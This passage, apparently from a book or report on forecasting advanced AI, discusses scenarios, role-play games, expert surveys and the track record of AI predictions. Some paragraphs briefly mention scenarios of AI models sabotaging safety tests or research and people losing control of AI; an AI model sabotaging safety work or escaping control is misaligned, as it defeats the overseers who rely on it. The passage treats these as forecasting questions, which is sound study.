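Marcus is right that the whole story is improbable, but its ending may not be. Every detailed account of the future is improbable, including the one that turns out to be true. If the exact route in *AI 2027* had a 1% chance and 30 other routes with the same chance also led to people losing control, the chance of that outcome would be 31%. If there were only two other routes, it would be 3%. To show that the ending is unlikely, a critic has to find an unlikely step that nearly every route includes. The growth of the progress multiplier may be such a step for a leap within a year, but probably not for a loss of control that takes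 several decades.

Writing several scenarios keeps any single story from getting all the attention, but it may not solve the problem. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political experts' forecasts, tested this and describes the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked people about the futures of Canada and Japan. For Canada, the possibilities included the country holding together and Quebec leaving. He then had participants consider more specific ways each outcome could happen.

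When forecasters imagined these branches, they rated them as more probable, and their totals for mutually exclusive outcomes exceeded 100%. The effect was strongest in the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory and were usually the better forecasters. They could easily think of ways for events to turn out differently, so they gave too many outcomes too much probability, which tended to make their forecasts less accurate.

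Scenarios could easily inflate forecasts about AI in the same way. Suppose a forecaster initially puts the chance that people lose control of AI at 20%. After reading stories about a stolen model, a sabotaged safety test and an arms race, the forecaster gives each route 15%. If the routes don't overlap, the total is now 45%, though none of the stories contained new evidence. The forecaster should also estimate the chance of each way that people might keep control, then scale all the probabilities so they add up to 100%. Even this doesn't help if the stories for one outcome are more convincing than the stories for the other.

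### What scenarios are good for

Many defenders of scenarios use them to find weaknesses in plans, not to estimate probabilities. An architect who walks through an imaginary fire in a building can find a locked exit without knowing whether the chance of a fire is 1% or 10%. Planners can likewise test a policy against several futures, though choosing between policies usually requires some idea of which futures are more likely.

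Lifland says the *AI 2027* team tried for a while to write a good ending for a world in which making AI safe takes much longer than a few months, but could not think of realistic political events that would provide enough time. Their failure doesn't prove that no such events exist, but it reveals a gap in any plan that relies on a short pause.

For the running question, a similar exercise could start with a government that pays for unemployment benefits by taxing wages. If AI did most of the work, more people would claim benefits while revenue from the tax fell. An official can discover this problem without knowing how likely that scenario is, and can then find out how long it would take to raise the money another way.

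Scenarios can also suggest questions worth forecasting. Few people would think to ask whether an AI company will report, before 2028, that one of its models has sabotaged safety research. *AI 2027* makes that question obvious, and people can check the answer. The scenario's writers don't need to estimate the probability themselves, and it is better if someone who hasn't just spent a year working on the story does it.

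### Playing it out

When one person writes a scenario, they decide what every character does, so all the characters may share the writer's blind spots. In a role-playing game, a different person plays each part. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of one such game, which had been run at 30 events and was later called Intelligence Rising. The game's designers hoped to use it to find plausible futures, important decisions and gaps in existing research.

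In the current version, teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to develop radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. An outside interviewer asked the three main facilitators what they had seen, and the researchers sorted the answers into twelve recurring patterns.

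Players often used espionage to steal AI models or the methods behind them. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams tended to reach the most powerful AI at about the same time. Companies usually sided with their own country's government, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players who signed them frequently cheated. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete.

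How often war breaks out in the 43 games depends partly on choices the designers made. They built a race into the game and decided how much damage a war would do to the players. If they doubled that damage, wars would probably become rarer in the game, but the chance of war in the real world would stay the same. The games therefore can't be treated as a sample of 43 possible futures. If war had broken out in 30 of them, for example, that wouldn't be grounds for putting the real chance of war at 70%.

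The players also aren't presidents or chief executives. Someone who starts a war over Taiwan in a game risks only losing the game, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. The twelve patterns are also based on what three people remembered, rather than on a tally of what happened in each game.

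The facilitators also report that running the games significantly increased their concern about a direct military conflict over AI. They may have learned something real about how a race escalates, but they had also watched people act out such conflicts for almost four years, and Tetlock's participants raised their probabilities after much less exposure. *AI 2027* used similar games to develop its story, so a pattern that appears in both the games and the story is weaker confirmation than it seems.

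A game is much better evidence that something *can* happen. If a player finds a way around an agreement that its designers thought had no loopholes, the designers have learned about a flaw, even if it happened only once. The cheating in Intelligence Rising raises the practical question of whether one government could detect a large training run that another had promised not to carry out. Engineers can test parts of a detection system directly, and forecasters can estimate when a working one might be ready.

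## What do experts know, and how should they be asked?

A government that wants to know when such a detection system might work will probably ask the engineers building its parts. It has to decide which engineers to ask, how to word the question, and what to do if they answer 2028, 2035 and "never". *Expert elicitation* means using a structured procedure to get probabilities or quantities from experts and combine them.

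AI researchers know things that outsiders don't, such as which training methods failed in unpublished experiments, but this knowledge doesn't make them good forecasters. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. The running question also requires knowledge of labor markets and politics. Participants in an AI risk workshop held by Jackson and colleagues noted that few people combine deep knowledge of another field with enough understanding of AI.

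### Three procedures

In a *one-shot survey*, researchers send many experts the same questions once and summarize the answers. This is cheap and can reach thousands of people, but the experts never hear each other's reasons, and the researchers can't easily find out what a puzzling answer meant.

The *Delphi method* lets experts respond to each other without meeting:

1. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
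2. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
3. The experts reconsider and answer again.
4. The facilitator repeats this until the answers stop changing much.

Because answers in a Delphi study are anonymous, a junior engineer can contradict a Nobel laureate, and experts can change their minds without embarrassment. Suppose five experts say that AI will be able to do most office work by 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2090, and in the second round all five answers fall between 2035 and 2050. The new answers contain more information than the old ones if the experts moved because one of them explained how long it takes to build power plants, but if they moved to avoid being the odd one out, they only look more certain. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI, conducted between 2014 and 2024. They also describe a newer version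 in which generative AI helps the group reach consensus, which may make the process faster and keep more experts from dropping out.

Neither procedure tests whether the experts are any good. The mathematician Roger Cooke's *classical model* does, by first giving them questions whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert states a low value (with a 5% chance that the truth is lower), a middle value (50%) and a high value (95%). These three values create four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. To measure how far the expert is from this, organizers calculate

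D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. The expert's *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck. An expert also gets an *informativeness score*, which is higher when the stated ranges are narrower. (Ranges a third as wide add about one point.) The expert's weight is calibration multiplied by informativeness.

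Here is an invented example with three experts and ten test questions. The last column shows the probability each expert gives to the event the organizers want to forecast.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of total weight | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 52% | 10% |
| Ben | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 2 | 48% | 20% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.4% | 70% |

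The simple average of the forecasts is 33%, while the average using Cooke's weights is 15%. Ben was somewhat overconfident on the test questions, but his ranges were narrow enough to earn him nearly as much weight as Ana. Carla's ranges were the narrowest, but they missed the true answer six times out of ten, so she gets almost no weight.

The method depends on test questions that resemble the real one. Engineers who want to know how often a new valve will fail can take test questions from the records of similar valves. For advanced AI, organizers could ask about next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of programming jobs advertised last month. But these questions test knowledge of existing AI in an economy that still depends on human work. Carla might do badly on them and still have a better understanding than Ana of what happens when that dependence ends. Organizers can't test that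 understanding directly, because nobody knows the right answers to questions about an economy with advanced AI.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review other ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, such as comparing their answers with other people's and observing how they behave while forecasting. Jackson and colleagues also discuss asking language models to play the role of experts. Language models are plentiful and cheap, and some studies find that their estimates correlate well with those of human experts. But nobody has established that their estimates of AI risk are accurate, and using AI to estimate the danger from AI is circular.

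### How the wording changes the date

In the fall of 2023, Grace and colleagues ran the largest one-shot survey on AI, with 2,778 researchers, and they published it in 2025. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents answered before AI agents could do programming tasks that take people many hours. But it is still the best demonstration of how much wording matters, because its designers randomly gave respondents different versions of the questions.

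The median date for machines that beat people at every task is 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor is 2116. The gap between the two has exceeded sixty years in all three editions of the survey since 2016. One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may remind people of obstacles they would overlook when thinking about "every task". Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

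Even the 2047 date combines two different answers. Half the respondents gave a year for a stated probability ("When will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half gave a probability for a stated year ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). Respondents asked the first way put even odds 17 years away, in about 2040, while those asked the second way put them 34 years away, in about 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

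The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction also varied with the question, from 38% to 51%.

Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, provided the wording stays the same. The date by which experts saw a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year in the previous six. Wording doesn't explain that shift, because even the version of the question that produced later dates in 2023 put the 50% point 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both versions combined in 2022.

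### The same people, every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track such changes, and plans to send its members five or six questions a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The researchers also recruited 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn about $167 per survey and typically spend 44 minutes on it, while superforecasters earn half as much and spend 90 minutes.

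For many questions, panelists give a range instead of a single number. One such question asks what share of American work hours will involve help from generative AI in 2030. An expert who gives 9% as a 25th percentile believes that there is a 25% chance of a lower figure. The scoring rule penalizes errors unevenly:

- if the outcome is higher than the forecast, the penalty is 0.25 × the error
- if the outcome is lower, the penalty is 0.75 × the error

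The penalty for this expert would be 1 point if the outcome were 13% and 3 points if it were 5%. As with the Brier score, an expert who wants the lowest expected penalty has to report what they really believe, in this case their real 25th percentile. LEAP also offers prizes for accuracy.

In its survey of April and May 2026, LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

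These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the experts' 80% chance of that happening gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches that of Grace and colleagues only by coincidence, because the older question also covered physical tasks, required only that the technology be feasible, and did not assume success by 2100.

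LEAP also asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the *Technological Richter Scale*, which the statistician Nate Silver modeled on the earthquake scale. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

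Because LEAP had asked the same question nine months earlier, the institute could follow 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. A one-shot survey could not have shown whether people had changed their minds or different people had replied. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most changed their estimates little, but about 15% raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by that much.

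### What economists expect

These ratings are too vague to answer the running question. Karger and colleagues asked for numbers instead. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

Participants first divided 100% among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate 47% and the rapid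 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

Participants then forecast what they actually expected to happen to the American economy, and what they would expect if each of the three scenarios came true. The table compares their median forecasts with those for the rapid scenario, covering annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 and labor force participation (the share of adults who work or are looking for work) in 2050. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

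| Group | Growth, as expected | Growth, rapid AI | Participation, as expected | Participation, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

In the economists' rapid scenario, the economy in 2050 is about 25% larger than they expect it to be. That would be a large change, but similar growth occurred in the decades after the Second World War. No group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some researchers think advanced AI could bring.

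Aging would also lower labor force participation. Economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050 in the slow scenario, so Karger and colleagues attribute the remaining 4.2 points of the fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. But economists expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario. The two forecasts are compatible because people who stop looking for work leave the labor force and don't count as unemployed. Anyone who watches only the unemployment rate could miss most of the effect. Economists also expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55% to 45% in the rapid scenario.

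There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range is 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s and 45.5% to 61% for participation in 2050. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, the result implied about a one-in-seven chance of participation below 45%.

### Pace or effects?

The economists disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do, not about how soon it would arrive. To see the difference, suppose two economists both predict 3% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 2.1% and 2.3%, and they disagree only about the pace of progress. Now suppose two others both give rapid progress a 14% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but with it one expects 3% and the other 7%. Their overall forecasts are 2.1% and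 2.7%, and they disagree only about the effects of rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues statistically separated disagreement between economists from each economist's own uncertainty. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the total variance into four parts, two from each source.

| Share of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
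|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about AI's pace | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about outcomes at a given pace | 16.1% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about AI's pace | 4.9% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Own uncertainty about outcomes at a given pace | 78.7% | 85.2% | 56.7% |

For growth and participation in 2030, disagreement about outcomes is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about pace, and for participation in 2050 it is about 200 times as large. The 2030 figures are more convincing evidence, because different expectations about AI progress after 2030 could account for some of the 39.7%.

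The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for what they actually expected. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about outcomes. This probably doesn't change the conclusion for growth in 2030. Economists' median forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, and the middle half of economists gave the slow scenario between 17% and 60%. Two economists at opposite ends of that range would differ by about 0.3 percentage points for this reason, and the actual disagreement was considerably larger. Karger and colleagues add that some people may have read the same scenario differently, but judge from the written explanations that this had a limited effect.

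Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty, so persuading the economists to agree would not make the future much easier to predict. They would probably learn more from evidence about AI's effects, such as what happens to workers in the first occupations it takes over, than from a better forecast of when the next model will arrive.

### Who answers, and what they gain

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% (147) completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and had fewer publications in top journals. The researchers also invited well-known economists, including Nobel laureates, but only two of these are in the final sample. People willing to spend eight hours forecasting the effects of AI may consider the subject more important than their colleagues do.

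The usual remedy is to reweight the answers. In LEAP's first survey, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Their answers should therefore each count about half as much. If they gave an event a 40% chance and everyone else gave it 20%, reweighting would lower the average from 25.6% to 22.8%. LEAP also gave more weight to employees of the leading AI companies, who made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. Murphy and colleagues found that reweighting barely changed their main results.

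Reweighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers have recorded. If two economists have the same age, country and publications, but one declined to answer because the subject seemed like hype, reweighting can't recover that opinion. Researchers could learn more by picking a random sample of the people who declined and offering them much more money for a few short answers.

Experts also need a reason to answer carefully. Karger and colleagues gave prizes for the best written explanations but not for accuracy, since the main outcomes won't be known until 2030 and 2050. LEAP can reward accuracy on questions that resolve sooner. But a large prize for the single best forecaster can make forecasts worse. Someone competing against 300 others is unlikely to win with a sensible, moderate forecast and may have a better chance with an extreme one.

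### Three hundred experts, one newspaper

Averaging many forecasts improves accuracy because individual errors partly cancel. Errors that everyone shares do not. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If the errors of 100 forecasters are uncorrelated, the variance of the error in their average forecast is 1% of σ², the variance of a single forecaster's error. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 31%, so the 100 forecasters are only about as good as three independent ones. Recruiting another thousand would hardly help.

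LEAP accidentally introduced a small error shared by all its panelists. Its question about work hours told them that current use was 2%, to save them from looking it up, but a later version of the same research gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. If the experts reached their forecasts by multiplying the current figure, they were all too low for the same reason, and comparing their forecasts would not reveal the error. Karger and colleagues suspect that the charts of past growth they showed participants in their own study may have had a similar effect, keeping forecasts close to historical rates.

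Researchers can test for this by showing the background figure to a random half of the panel. They can also recruit people who learn about AI in different ways, though this is difficult. LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, perhaps because the evidence points the same way in every field, or because they all read the same articles. Their written explanations can help researchers work out which. If 50 experts cite the same chart, their forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50 independent ones.

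### One in a hundred or one in a thousand

Some of the most important questions about human control concern events that many experts consider very unlikely. Few people have a clear sense of the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance, yet a government might reasonably spend ten times as much to prevent the more likely event.

Scoring gives experts little reason to be careful with very small probabilities. A forecaster who believes 0.1% and writes 1% worsens their expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. One who believes 50% and writes 40% worsens it by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A logarithmic score penalizes forecasters much more when an event they called nearly impossible happens, but it would still take thousands of resolved questions to tell good forecasters of rare events from bad ones.

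How the experts' answers are summarized also matters. If 99 experts say 0.1% and one says 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 0.2%. One person has roughly doubled the mean, and that person may be confused or may be the only one who has noticed a real danger. A report on such a survey should give both figures and that person's reasons.

Organizers can make small probabilities easier to think about by offering comparisons, such as drawing the one red ball from a bag of 100 or 1,000. They can also ask about the steps that would lead to the event, each of which has a more familiar probability. Multiplying those probabilities has the difficulties that Carlsmith's critics raised, but experts can at least argue about a particular step.

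### When the panel is the judge

No official statistic will show when AGI has arrived, so LEAP asked its panelists whether, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that it exists. This question can be scored, but answering it partly involves predicting the panelists' opinions. Someone might expect AGI in 2040 but also expect the panel to argue about the definition until 2045. The panel is also planned to run for much less time than the question covers.

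Such questions easily cause confusion, and LEAP's first report misdescribed the answers to one of them. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a rapid-progress scenario. But LEAP had asked what *percentage of its panelists* would choose that scenario as the closest match in 2030. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose it.

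Two experts can expect the same share of the panel to choose a scenario while disagreeing about how likely that scenario is. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Another expert gives rapid progress only an 8% chance but has less faith in the panel, and expects 70% to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, which also gives 24%. Nobody could tell from their answers that the first expert considers rapid progress two and a half times as likely as the second does. Correcting the report also couldn't establish which question the panelists thought they were answering, and at least one has said he misread it.

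The economists' 14% is easier to interpret, because Karger and colleagues did ask for probabilities. But they too asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, so an economist who thinks experts exaggerate progress should have given a higher probability than the one they believed themselves.

Where possible, organizers can avoid the problem by tying a question to something measurable, such as the share of adults in the labor force. Where they can't, they can ask each expert two questions. The first is the expert's own probability of rapid progress, which nobody can score objectively. The second is what share of the panel will say that it happened, which LEAP can check in 2030. The two experts in the example would then show their disagreement by answering 20% and 8% to the first question, though both would answer 24% to the second.

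## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

Many of LEAP's answers can't be graded until 2030, but people have been making predictions about AI since the 1950s, and the dates in many of them have passed. The best-documented test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats to humanity. The institute asked 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the end of the century.

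The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament in which participants forecast alone, then in a team from their own group, then in a mixed team, and finally after seeing another team's work. They could earn money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about the more distant future, the institute also rewarded people who correctly predicted what other participants would say.

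The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster's figures were 9% and 1%. The two groups' forecasts were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

The participants still disagreed after four months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

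But the two sides might also have held different theories that give the same forecasts for the next few years. Someone can expect ordinary progress on AI tests until 2025 and still think that a much more capable AI would be impossible to control. The format may also have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many of the people meant to do the persuading had left.

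In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Both groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

### What had happened by mid-2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on four AI results that occurred:

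| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, which would prove little. If the results were independent, this combination would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in AI would raise all four scores together. If the four results counted as only one, the ratio would be about 2.5.

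Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. People who study a technology may simply expect more from it, which would explain why the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on both of these questions.

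Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants still failed to beat two rules that require no expertise, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have failed on the four AI results, so its success depends on the mix of questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they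 beat the trend rule.

### Accurate about 2024, divided about 2100

The institute had hoped to use the short-range questions to decide whom to trust on the long-range ones. If the most accurate participants had consistently given low estimates of existential risk, other people would have had a reason to lower theirs. But all the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk were close to zero.

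In this tournament, the better forecasters were no less worried about AI than the others, so a government can't cite them as a reason to dismiss warnings about it. People who expect a catastrophe can't claim that those forecasters agree with them either.

The result does not show that short-range forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Testing that would require comparing people's accuracy in 2024 with their accuracy in 2100, which nobody can do yet. A few dozen questions also measure skill imprecisely, which can hide a real correlation. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.4, but three-quarters of the variation in people's scores is luck. The correlation between scores and risk estimates would be only 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2.

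More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Another is about labor force participation in developed countries, which bears directly on the running question.

### Newer scores

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. The 421 respondents were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened:

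| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

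The respondents did well on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. This may be partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If they multiplied the figure they were given, this made their forecast too low by a factor of about 1.4. They would also have expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold when it grew about 4.8-fold, which accounts for another factor of 1.4.

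Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, a year of results gave little evidence of whose long-run view was better.

LEAP's panel was much too cautious about mathematics. In 2025 it put a 20% chance on AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize) by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI proof that solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054. Todd, also a LEAP panelist, gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

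The panel also underestimated AI progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the exact score is not very informative. The forecast was still too low.

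In May, METR's 80% time horizon nearly reached the level the panel had forecast for the end of 2026, as the section on trend lines described. By then, the superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

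Todd finds that forecasts of AI revenue were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Many of these misses may have come from uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, which is how Todd explains many of his own. Other forecasters who expected a return to the older trend would have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and time horizons.

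### Predictions that came too early

Looking only at tests that AI passed ahead of schedule makes forecasters seem too cautious, but collections of public predictions can give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent forecasts and has settled five. The forecast of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025.

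Todd is kinder to the leaders of AI companies, who he thinks were mostly only a little too optimistic. He thinks what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. His view can be consistent with the ledger, which records a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss. A year's delay may matter a great deal to a company deciding what to buy next quarter, but it makes little difference to a forecast for 2050.

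Some predictions were too early by much more than a year. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, autonomous vehicles from all companies provided 0.27% of American rideshare trips. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes Musk's guess from April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. In August 2026, Musk predicted AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027.

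Forecasters have also expected AI to have larger social effects than it has had so far. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was right about many technical developments, but Nardo (2026) lists several of its political and cultural misses in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Kokotajlo had expected a surge of AI propaganda, but he now says there was less than he feared. He also says he was probably wrong to expect AI systems that changed people's political views. The AI Digest respondents similarly overestimated public concern.

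Skeptics have made large errors too. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22% in both 2024 and 2025.

In these examples, the direction of the error depends on what people were forecasting. Since 2022 they have mostly underestimated test scores, and they have often overestimated developments that also required hospitals, roads or voters to change. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because AI companies earn it only when customers adopt their products. The pattern also comes from predictions that somebody chose to write about, so it is weaker evidence than the tournament, where the institute fixed the questions in advance.

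### The longer record

Some of the oldest forecasts were far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The archive includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often early researchers were right.

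Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) took a more systematic approach in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They collected 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were very similar to those of non-experts, and predictions whose dates had not yet passed were very similar to those that had already failed.

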